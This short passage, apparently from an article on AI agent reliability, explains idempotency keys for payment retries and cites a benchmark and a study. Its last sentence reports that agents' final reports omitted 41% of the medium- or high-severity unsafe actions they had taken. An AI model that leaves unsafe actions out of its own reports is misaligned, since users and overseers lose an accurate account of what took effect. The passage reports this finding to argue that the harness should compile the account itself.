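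Retrying a payment is risky when the reply was lost, because the first attempt may have gone through. Many payment services use an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to the request and reuses on every retry. The service recognises the label and doesn't make the payment again. Sigdel and Baral include such keys in their benchmark, along with writes that only partly succeed.

When the agent can neither finish nor reverse a task, the user needs an exact account of which steps took effect. The harness should compile that account from the trace, because the agents' final reports in Jha and colleagues' study omitted 41% of the medium- or high-severity unsafe actions the agents had carried out.
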